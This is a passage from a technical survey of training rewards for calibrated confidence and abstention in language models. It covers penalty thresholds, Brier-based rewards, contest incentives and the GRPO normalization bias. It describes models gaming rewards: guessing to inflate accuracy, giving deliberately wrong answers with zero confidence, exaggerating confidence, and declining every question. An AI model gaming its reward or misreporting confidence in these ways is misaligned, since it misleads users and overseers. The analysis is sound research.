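| Programming | 0.89 → 1.38 | 27% → 48% | 0.53 → 0.37 |

The lists contained more correct answers on every task and took less than half as many tokens. On medical diagnosis, however, the top answer was less accurate. The best list includes the most likely diagnosis, so the reward doesn't require this drop in accuracy, but it gives no bonus for putting that diagnosis first.

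Calibration got worse on the questions with missing evidence. The correct answer appeared in the list less than 30% of the time, so honest confidences would usually add up to far less than 100%, but the model kept writing confidences that added up to 100%. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a habit from before training, which reinforcement learning could in principle have overcome. The penalty may have been too small to help. For instance, if the true probabilities were 0.19, 0.05 and 0.03, stating 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would lower the expected reward by only about 0.06, while each correct answer adds 1.

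## Rewards that set a threshold for answering

A model can also report its uncertainty by declining to answer. "I don't know" carries less information than a probability, but users understand it immediately. Developers can encourage a model to say it by penalizing wrong answers, as many exams do. The size of the penalty determines how confident the model should be before it answers.

### From penalty to threshold

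Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that graders give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The threshold t is a number from 0 up to 1, and the question states it openly. An answer with success probability p then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being correct has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. An answer with a 70% chance has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should say "I don't know".

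Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use a version that is easier to explain. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. If "I don't know" earns 75% of the credit, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure. Subtracting t from these scores and dividing by 1 − t gives the original scores, so the threshold is the same.

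Setting t = 0 gives correctness-only grading, under which declining to answer never scores better than guessing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even under WildBench's instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than an answer with factual errors.

A model that guesses more can therefore score higher on accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but with a penalty of 1 point per error, it scores −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini scores −0.05. When the researchers told both models to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate (21.8% against 20.2%), so its lower accuracy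 on the ordinary test did not come from knowing less.

### What a single threshold elicits

A reward with a threshold t gives the model an incentive to report only whether its probability of success is above or below t. If the model states a confidence with each answer, and the answer counts only when that confidence is at least 0.75, then an answer with a success probability of 0.8 earns 0.2 on average whether the model states 0.76 or 0.99. The reward is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and a reader who sees "99%" after such training can infer only that the answer passed the threshold.

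If the threshold changes, the model's stated confidence is also no longer a reliable guide to whether it should answer. Suppose the developer raises the threshold to 0.9. The same answer, with a stated confidence of 0.99, still passes but now loses 1 point on average. Further training at the new threshold would push the stated confidence below 0.9, even though the answer is as likely to be correct as before.

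Asking a model the same question at several thresholds would show more about its confidence than asking at just one. If it answers at 0.75 and declines at 0.9, its estimated probability of being correct is between the two. This works only if the model adjusts to the threshold in the prompt.

### How models respond to a stated penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with prompts that stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. No model declined to answer any of the 1,273 medical exam questions at any penalty, although error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. With a penalty of 100, a model with a 6% error rate loses about 5 points per question on average, whereas it would lose none by declining every question.

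The penalty had some effect on harder questions. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o declined to answer 5% of the time with no penalty and 21% of the time with a penalty of 100. But on one arithmetic problem, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that "I don't know" was the safest answer given the penalty, and then gave a wrong number.

Kalai and colleagues ran a similar test in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more SimpleQA questions as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

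### Training with a fixed penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty for wrong answers into the training reward. They trained a separate copy of a model for each penalty λ, giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Under this reward, a model's expected score is highest if it answers only when its probability of being correct is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.91 for a penalty of 10.

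The main test used Qwen3-1.7B and logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Trained without a penalty, the model answered almost every puzzle and got 84% right. Training with a penalty of 1 raised accuracy on the puzzles it still answered to 95%, and a penalty of 10 raised it to over 99%. The model trained with a penalty of 10 declined about 10% of the easy puzzles and over 95% of the hard ones.

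With a penalty of 20, the model learned to decline every puzzle, which earns 0 points. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 would have done better, earning 0.56 points per puzzle under the penalty of 20. That copy also went through a phase of declining 97% of easy puzzles, but it recovered. The copy trained with a penalty of 20 may have stayed in that phase because a model that never answers gets no feedback on which answers would have earned points.

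The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on difficult competition mathematics. The last two columns of the table show each model's results with a penalty of 1 or 10.

| Penalty in training | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | about 0% | 11.4% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | about 6% | 6.3% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
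| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Each model trained with a penalty for wrong answers does best under that penalty. The penalty of 1 removed about five wrong answers for each correct one lost. Raising it from 1 to 10 removed about seven correct answers for each wrong one, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least seven times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The researchers chose when to stop training using the same problems they scored the models on, so the scores may be slightly too high.

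They also trained a model to state its confidence, using the reward from Damani and colleagues, and applied the thresholds after training. This model did as well as the fixed-penalty models when errors carried no penalty, but worse at every other penalty. A developer who knows the penalty for an error in advance may therefore do better to train for that penalty directly.

*TruthRL* (2025) uses a fixed penalty of 1 for wrong answers and explains how it works within GRPO, which reinforces responses that score above the average for their prompt. Suppose that of four attempts at a question, two are wrong and two are "I don't know". Under a correctness-only reward, all four score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. With the penalty, the wrong answers score −1 and the average is −0.5, so GRPO reinforces "I don't know" and discourages the wrong answers. In groups like this one, the share of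 "I don't know" rose steadily during training.

### Putting the threshold in the prompt

Training a new model for every penalty takes a lot of compute. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train one model that adapts to different penalties. For each training problem, they drew a threshold at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt with the scoring rule, and applied the matching penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and tested it on competition problems.

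The attempt failed because the model declined about equally often regardless of the threshold in the prompt. It declined too often even at t = 0, where wrong guesses carry no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at t = 1, where it should never have answered. Wu and colleagues attribute this to noise from constantly changing thresholds. They describe the experiment as preliminary and report only its first 60 training steps.

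A longer run by Mohamadi and colleagues went slightly better. They drew the penalty from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and their model declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose. But its rate of declining rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, scored slightly better than the model trained on varying penalties, which seems to have learned mostly from the average.

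If that is how such models learn, Wu and colleagues' thresholds penalized wrong answers especially heavily. When every t between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average penalty, t/(1 − t), is infinite, so a model that ignored t would do best by declining every question. This may partly explain the refusals at t = 0, although GRPO normally rescales the rewards for each prompt, which reduces the largest penalties.

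### Averaging over all thresholds

Wu and colleagues' solution was to remove the threshold from the prompt. The model states a confidence q once. Its reward is the average of the scores its answer would get at every threshold t, counting the answer only where q is at least t.

Take the scores of 1 for a correct answer, t for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. At thresholds up to q the answer counts, and at thresholds above q the model gets t whether or not the answer is right. If all thresholds have equal weight, the averages are

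if correct: q + ∫ t dt, from t = q to 1, which is q + (1 − q²)/2

if wrong: ∫ t dt, from t = q to 1, which is (1 − q²)/2.

Doubling these and subtracting 1, which doesn't affect the best report, gives 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. Since 2q − q² equals 1 − (1 − q)², the reward is

correctness − Brier loss,

with correctness equal to 1 or 0. This is the reward that Damani and colleagues had proposed by adding the two terms together. Its expected value is

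2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²,

which is highest at q = p. For an answer with a success probability of 0.8, stating 0.8 earns 0.640, stating 0.76 earns 0.638 and stating 0.99 earns 0.604, so the reward now distinguishes reports that a single threshold treats alike.

An honest report earns p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns nothing. The Brier loss alone does not give the model this incentive, because Schervish's mixture of thresholds penalizes withholding a correct answer but not withholding a wrong one, whereas here the model gets t for withholding either.

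*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* proves that the thresholds can be weighted in other ways. As long as no weight is negative and the average is finite, a model can't raise its expected reward by misreporting its confidence or deliberately giving a worse answer. At any one threshold t, the highest expected score is the larger of t and p, the probability that the answer is correct. This score never falls as p rises, so the weighted average doesn't either. If every threshold has positive weight, reporting the true confidence gives a strictly higher expected reward than reporting any other.

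Wu and colleagues also tried weighting each threshold t in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), which puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. The total weight would be infinite, so they left out thresholds within a small distance ε of either end. The last row of this table gives the resulting reward, where L = ln((1 − ε)/ε).

| Weights | Scores averaged | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
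| Equal | 1, t and 0, then rescaled | 2q − q² | −q² |
| Equal | 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t) | q | q + ln(1 − q) |
| Mostly near 0 and 1 | 1, t and 0, then rescaled | ln(q/ε)/L | ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε))/L |

The reward in the last row equals correctness minus the log loss divided by L, up to a constant. If ε is 0.01, L is about 4.6, and a wrong answer with 99% confidence earns −1. The reward scores any higher confidence as 99%, so it avoids the unlimited losses of the ordinary log score but can't distinguish 99.2% from 99.9%.

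The middle row comes from averaging Kalai and colleagues' original scores with equal weights. Converting between the two versions of the score changes nothing at a single threshold, but the factor 1 − t changes how much each threshold contributes to an average, so the middle row penalizes overstatement more than understatement. At a success probability of 0.8, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.039 and stating 0.7 lowers it by 0.019. In the first row, each lowers it by 0.010. Models trained on the averaged rewards became much better calibrated, as discussed in a later section.

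### How often current models guess

Leading models differ widely in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% on the company's AA-Omniscience test for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

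We can't tell from these rates which reward a company used in training. A correctness-only reward encourages guessing, but so can the examples a model imitates during fine-tuning and the instructions in its prompt. GPT-5-mini's rate, calculated in the same way from Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA results, was 25% on the plain questions and 98% when instructed to always guess. A low rate doesn't show good judgment either, since a model that declines every question has a rate of 0%.

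### Objections to changing the benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks, not just specialized ones, to include a stated penalty for errors. Better models won't make this unnecessary, because some questions will stay unanswerable, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public, and scoring by accuracy will still reward guessing at them.

Kalai and colleagues argue that separate tests for false statements aren't enough, because developers choose models and methods largely by headline accuracy. To illustrate this, they tried a simple way of reducing errors, in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. On ordinary SimpleQA, this lowered the accuracy of all four models, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 71% to 61%. When the questions stated a penalty of 1, the method raised every model's score, with Gemini rising from 0.46 to 0.55.

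The method also helped when models were told that errors carried no penalty, but the researchers had changed it there to pick the better of the two answers instead of declining. It also improved scores when graders penalized errors without telling the models, raising Gemini's from 0.43 to 0.52. Penalizing errors is therefore enough to reward this kind of caution, and stating the penalty lets a model adjust to it.

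A more serious difficulty is that people rarely tell a model how sure it should be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use. Such tests could also measure whether a model, without being told, treats a mistake about an elevator's weight limit as more serious than one about an acronym. But a grader who states no threshold still applies one, and grading by accuracy alone sets it at 0. Testing at several stated thresholds avoids the need to agree on one, although the experiments above suggest that many models would do badly at the higher ones.

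Benchmarks could instead score stated confidence. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, already reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues object that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% each time and have perfect calibration. This is a good argument against using calibration error alone, but correctness minus Brier loss would give that model 0 points per question and a model that was always right and certain 1 point. A better formula is harder to use against their other argument, that some users ignore low-confidence warnings and may be safer if the model withholds doubtful answers.

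## Lexicographic, gated and contest rewards

A developer who wants both correct answers and honest confidence can rank the two goals instead of adding their scores. A lexicographic reward compares responses on one criterion and uses the next only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only when the first letters match.

### Why the order matters

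Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a 0.6 probability of being correct and its second-best has a 0.3. The model could also give an answer that is certain to be wrong.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Expected accuracy | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 60% | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Best | 90% | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Second-best | 30% | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Deliberate error | 0% | 0 | 0 |

If expected accuracy comes first, the top two rows tie because the stated number doesn't affect accuracy. The Brier loss then breaks the tie in favor of 60%, so honest reporting remains optimal.

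If expected Brier loss comes first, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence ranks highest, because its loss is 0 and only an answer that is certain to be correct could match it. Training has produced this result too. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell below 0.1% on all four datasets when the Brier score was the only reward.

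It also matters whether the developer compares averages or single outcomes. If the Brier loss on a single graded answer breaks the tie between the top two rows, "90%" wins more often than "60%", as in the paired comparisons in the section on rankings. A model that maximizes its number of wins would therefore exaggerate its confidence, even though accuracy is still compared first.

A strict order also ignores calibration whenever two versions of a model differ in accuracy, even when the gap is as small as 70.2% against 70.0% and may be noise. Subtracting λ times the Brier loss from correctness avoids this problem. The average reward for an honest report is then (1 − λ)p + λp², which rises with p when λ is between 0 and 1, so the best response is the same as with accuracy first. When λ is above 1, deliberately wrong answers earn more reward than real attempts on hard questions.

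### Average coverage first, width second

A similar order could apply to intervals, first requiring 90% of outcomes to fall inside them and then favoring the narrowest. However, a model can meet that requirement on average without meeting it on each kind of question.

Suppose half the outcomes are uniform between 0 and 1, half are uniform between 0 and 10, and the model can distinguish the two kinds in advance. Honest 90% intervals have widths of 0.9 and 9, which average 4.95. The model could instead use a width of 1 for the first kind, covering every outcome, and a width of 8 for the second, covering 80%. Average coverage is still 90%, but the average width falls to 4.5.

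The second set wins because each extra percentage point of coverage adds 0.01 to the interval's width on an easy question and 0.1 on a hard one. With a coverage target of 50%, the model would do best to cover every easy outcome and no hard ones. A user with a hard question would then get a zero-width interval labeled 50%.

The interval score from the section on numeric forecasts removes this incentive because it penalizes each miss on the question where it happens. The honest intervals have an average score of 5.23 and the uneven ones 5.50, where lower is better.

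Some published criteria use average coverage. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) describes one, the Coverage Width-based Criterion, which Khosravi and colleagues introduced in 2011. It divides the average width by the range of the outcomes and, if coverage is below the target, multiplies the result by a penalty factor. Lower scores are better. In the example, the uneven intervals score better (0.45) than the honest ones (0.495). The criterion also doesn't reliably put coverage first. Intervals of zero width get the best possible score, 0, because multiplying zero by any penalty gives zero.

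Training losses can create the same pressure. *Quantile-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) adds a width penalty to a coverage loss and notes that the network prioritizes reducing width as coverage approaches the target. If the loss measures coverage only on average, the network can remove the most width for the least lost coverage by narrowing its intervals on hard cases. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) combines rewards for coverage and short intervals with a reward based on the interval score, which at least penalizes each miss.

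Checking coverage separately for each group of questions also helps, but only for groups the developer has thought of. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook on a method for building intervals with guaranteed average coverage, such intervals may contain the true answer too rarely in one group and too often in another. Guarantees are possible for a large group chosen in advance, but some stronger guarantees are impossible without further assumptions.

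The incentive to shift coverage is a theoretical result. Uneven coverage in a trained model would not prove that the model had learned to shift it, because Qin and Andriushchenko found much lower coverage for very large numbers in models that were only prompted for 90% intervals.

### Bonuses that only correct answers can earn

A gated reward pays for one thing only if another condition holds. A developer worried about deliberate errors might pay the calibration bonus only for correct answers, so that a wrong answer with 0% confidence earns nothing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 + β(1 − (1 − q)²), where β is a positive weight, and a wrong one earns 0. The expected reward is

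p × [1 + β(1 − (1 − q)²)],

which is highest at q = 1 for every p above 0. Even an answer with a 5% chance of being correct should come with a claim of certainty. The formula uses the Brier loss for correct answers but leaves out the Brier loss for wrong ones, which is what makes high confidence risky.

Penalizing wrong answers as well is not enough if the penalty has the wrong shape. *SEVA* (2026) trains a model to check whether sources support factual claims, with a bonus of 0.15q for a correct verdict and a penalty of 0.10q for a wrong one. The expected value is

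0.15pq − 0.10(1 − p)q = (0.25p − 0.10)q,

so the best report is 100% if p is above 0.4 and 0% if it is below. The paper defends the unequal weights on the grounds that an overconfident error costs more than a confident correct answer is worth. That argument calls for the larger weight on errors, but the reward puts it on correct verdicts. Swapping the weights would only move the cutoff to 0.6.

The pull towards 0% and 100% is again a derived result. The paper's training results show a different side effect, a leftover bias towards negative verdicts, which the paper attributes to this term.

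### The Margin-Separated Calibration Reward

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, designed a reward under which every correct answer outscores every wrong one. They were studying models that use tools, and found that web search made a small model more overconfident. On questions that it got wrong under every setup, its average confidence was 88% without search and 95% after training to search. Their Margin-Separated Calibration Reward (MSCR) is

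1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) if the answer is correct

−β₂q² if it is wrong,

where β₁ and β₂ are positive weights. A correct answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0.

The margin does not make honest reporting optimal. The slope of the expected reward in q is

2β₁p(1 − q) − 2β₂(1 − p)q,

and setting it to zero gives the best report:

q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p)).

This equals p only if the two weights are equal. Otherwise the reward multiplies the honest odds, p/(1 − p), by β₁/β₂:

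| Success probability | Best report if β₁ = 2β₂ | Best report if β₁ = β₂ | Best report if β₂ = 2β₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 82% | 70% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 90% | 82% |

All three versions reward confident correct answers most, followed by hesitant correct answers, hesitant errors and confident errors. The best report therefore depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order.

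For any weights, a model that reports optimally gets more reward as p rises, so it has no reason to answer wrongly on purpose. The optimal report also rises with p, so a developer who knows both weights could convert the reports back into honest probabilities.

With equal weights β, the reward reduces to a familiar one. It equals 1 + β times

correctness − (β/(1 + β)) × Brier loss.

Setting β to 1/2 gives 1.5 times the difference between correctness and a third of the Brier loss. Xuan and colleagues tested that one-third weighting as a separate reward, alongside correctness minus the full Brier loss. They trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters to search a copy of Wikipedia and answer questions. The table shows their results averaged over the three models and three sets of questions.

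| Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and format only | 44.0% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Correctness − Brier loss | 33.8% | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Correctness − ⅓ Brier loss | 44.3% | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| MSCR | 45.7% | 0.24 | 0.74 |

MSCR had higher accuracy and lower ECE than the one-third weighting in all nine comparisons, though these come from only three pairs of trained models. Xuan and colleagues conclude that strict separation between the rewards for correct and wrong answers is essential. That could explain why models kept their accuracy under both of these rewards but not under the full Brier weighting. It can't explain the gap between the two, because the one-third weighting also separates correct answers, which earn at least 2/3, from wrong ones, which earn at most 0. The paper doesn't give the values of β₁ and β₂, so the gap could come from the weights or from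 chance.

The full Brier weighting reduced accuracy even though an honest attempt earns p² on average and a deliberate error earns 0. This is probably because the models started out overconfident. An attempt with confidence q earns 2pq − q² on average, which is negative whenever q is more than twice p. Before reinforcement learning, the smallest model answered 34% of one question set correctly with search, and its confidence when wrong averaged 90%. If it stated 90% throughout, an attempt would earn about −0.19, so it would earn more by giving up with 0% confidence, which earns 0. Stating 34% would earn more still, at 0.12, but training can find giving up first. Under MSCR with both weights at 1/2, the overconfident attempt earns about 0.25.

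This loss of accuracy does not always occur. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on one of the same datasets, but supplied the passages instead of a search tool. Accuracy was 65.0% with the full Brier weighting and 65.7% with a reward for correctness alone.

The results also suggest that the models never learned to report intermediate probabilities. If a model states only 0% or 100%, its ECE and Brier score are equal, because both are the share of answers it misjudges. For two of the three models trained with MSCR, the ECE and Brier score differed by at most 0.003 on every question set. Honest reports of 40% or 60% would have raised the Brier score well above the ECE. The experiment shows that MSCR helped models separate correct answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't test the formula for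 the best report.

### Rewarding only the best forecaster

A contest can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs even when it uses a proper scoring rule. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which two forecasters compete for a prize that goes to the one with the better Brier score. The first thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, so her chance of winning rises to 80%, although her expected Brier loss also rises slightly, from 0.16 to 0.18.

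In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), Lichtendahl and Winkler found that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1, which makes well-calibrated people look overconfident. People do behave strategically in real contests. Witkowski and colleagues cite the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, who modeled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish.

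Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, study contests between forecasters who all have the same information. With enough forecasters, everyone exaggerates to 0% or 100% on every event in equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only their own report. If rain has a 70% chance and there are 100 forecasters, about 70 say 100% and 30 say 0%. Each then has a 1% chance of winning, because 70 people share a 70% chance and 30 share a 30% chance. The average forecast is about right, although nobody reports their true belief of 70%.

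A forecaster who is far ahead has the opposite incentive, to report cautiously, as Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. Suppose the leader knows that each of many independent events has a 90% chance, while her rivals know nothing and say 50%. If she reports 90%, she wins when more than 70% of the events happen, but if she reports 70%, she wins when more than 60% do. The lower report reduces her expected score but makes her more likely to win, so adding more events does not make honesty optimal. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two forecasters will be approximately honest if they are uncertain enough about each other's skill and about the outcomes.

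*The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) finds that winner-take-all contests spread forecasts too far apart. Forecasters who want a reputation for being well informed may instead move their reports towards the prior average, if the market expects them to be honest.

Language models can face the same selection pressure through leaderboards. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that many questions may depend on one event, such as an election. If the election is a toss-up and decides every question, an honest model gives 50% on each one. A model that forecasts as if one party were certain to win will outscore every honest model half the time. The paper recommends testing models on several separate periods, and says it is unclear whether current models use this strategy, since their forecasts are not very consistent with one another.

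### A truthful contest

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly optimal if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some different reports must lead to the same result.

Their solution is a lottery called ELF. With n forecasters, forecaster i wins with probability

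1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the score is a strictly proper rule between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier loss. The idea of subtracting the others' average comes from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004). A forecaster can't influence that average, so she maximizes her chance of winning by maximizing her own expected score. In the two-person example, the first forecaster believes she will win with probability 0.505 if she reports 80% and 0.494 if she reports 95%. Dividing each score by the total would also produce probabilities that add up to 1, but the total depends on the outcome, and this would bring back the incentive to misreport.

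Making the contest truthful makes its choice of winner less reliable. No forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so the best of ten wins at most 20% of the time. For a single event with two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no truthful contest that always favors the more accurate forecaster can pick her more often than this one does.

For many independent events, a second version, I-ELF, holds a lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as events are added. Honesty remains optimal only if forecasters believe that one event's outcome gives no information about the others, which rules out a set of questions that all depend on one election. *WOMAC* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee for an idealized contest. If forecasters' errors are symmetric around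 the truth and certain other conditions hold, nobody gains by misreporting as long as the others are honest.

These contest results concern forecasters who reason strategically and are not observations of trained models, but they bear on how a developer should compare a model's responses during training. Rewarding only the best-scoring response in a group would create a contest and encourage exaggeration. GRPO instead subtracts the group's average reward, which by itself leaves the honest report optimal. But it usually also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which depends on the outcomes.

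## How the training algorithm changes what a proper reward teaches

A strictly proper reward makes the honest report the best one on average, but no training run computes that average. Training takes many small steps, each estimated from a few sampled responses and their grades, and these steps can lead away from the honest report or stop well short of it. GRPO divides by the spread of a group's rewards, which can by itself stop a proper reward from favoring the honest report.

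### One GRPO update in numbers

Suppose a model forecasts an event that has a 70% chance of happening, and its reward is minus the Brier loss. GRPO samples four forecasts of this event, two of 70% and two of 90%. The reward scores all four against the same outcome.

If the event happens, the 70% forecasts earn −0.09 and the 90% forecasts earn −0.01, which is 0.04 above the group's average. If it doesn't happen, the 70% forecasts earn −0.49 and the 90% forecasts earn −0.81, which is 0.16 below average. GRPO then divides each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

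| For a forecast of 90% | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group average | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Standard deviation of the group | 0.04 | 0.16 | |
| After dividing | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

The average is negative before the division, so training would make 90% less likely, as it should, but the division makes the average positive, so training makes 90% more likely. The Brier loss discourages overconfidence because the penalty for a rare miss is four times the gain from a common success. The division removes that difference in size, so training responds only to which forecast came closer.

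Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derive the general form. For a large group, the average signal for a forecast q is approximately

p × (S(q, 1) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) × (S(q, 0) − μ₀)/σ₀,

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same quantities if it doesn't. Without the two σs, this is the correct signal. While the model's forecasts are spread evenly over the whole scale, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal and the division does no harm. Once the forecasts gather above 50%, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁, which shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. The forecasts then rise, and σ₀ grows further relative to σ₁.

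The rates from the section on proper rules show where this ends. As q rises, a proper reward rises at a rate of (1 − q)G″(q) if the event happens and falls at a rate of qG″(q) if it doesn't. If the forecasts cluster around q with a standard deviation of s, then σ₁ is about (1 − q)G″(q)s and σ₀ is about qG″(q)s. A forecast that lies a distance d above the center of the cluster therefore gets

p × d/s − (1 − p) × d/s = (2p − 1) × d/s.

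Both q and G″ cancel, so for a tight cluster, GRPO turns every smooth, strictly proper rule into the linear rule from *REHEARSE*, which pushes forecasts up when p is above one half and down when p is below it.

### GRPO, PPO and RLOO on random outcomes

Bereket and Leskovec trained models with GRPO, PPO and RLOO, all with the log score as the reward. PPO subtracts a critic's prediction of the reward, and RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group. Unlike GRPO, neither divides by the spread of the group's rewards. The researchers also ran GRPO without this division. Its training signal then equals the correct signal multiplied by (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of responses in the group, so only the size of the steps changes.

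The first test used 10,000 artificial yes/no questions in 20 categories, each with a randomly chosen rate of "yes" answers. The model was just a table of probabilities over 99 possible forecasts, from 1% to 99%. In the second test, Qwen3-4B predicted whether turning down a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in human cells, and the outcomes came from laboratory experiments.

| Algorithm | ECE, artificial questions | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments |
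|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the artificial questions, the model trained with GRPO ended up forecasting 99% for every category with a rate above one half and 1% for every category below it, exactly as the linear rule would. These forecasts favored the correct outcome 75.1% of the time, so 99% confidence was 23.9 points too high. All four methods were about equally good at picking the more likely outcome, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. In the gene experiment, GRPO's reward on held-out questions began to fall early in training, so the algorithm was moving the model away from the optimum of its own reward.

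Omitting the division is a simple fix, and these results are good evidence that it works. Bereket and Leskovec also found that PPO's clipping, which limits how far one batch of samples can change the model, caused no bias. For the Brier score, they only calculated the signals, which were distorted in the same way.

When a model states confidence in its own answer, each response has its own grade. A group with both correct and wrong answers has one standard deviation, so dividing by it scales both kinds of response equally. But a model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time gets all eight responses in a group right 43% of the time, and almost never gets all eight wrong. In an all-correct group, the rewards differ only because the stated confidences differ, and dividing by that small spread magnifies the push towards 100%. So the bias should appear here too, although the experiments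 above didn't test this case.

### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Rewarding both correctness and calibration sometimes reduces accuracy. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the two goals conflict for any overconfident model.

Their argument compares two directions in which training could move the model's weights. One raises accuracy by making correct responses more likely. The other improves calibration, which for an overconfident model means lowering its average confidence. If confident responses are more often correct than hesitant ones, then making correct responses more likely also raises average confidence. The proof measures the agreement between the two directions with an inner product, which works out to

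−(slope of the calibration loss in confidence) × covariance(correctness, confidence).

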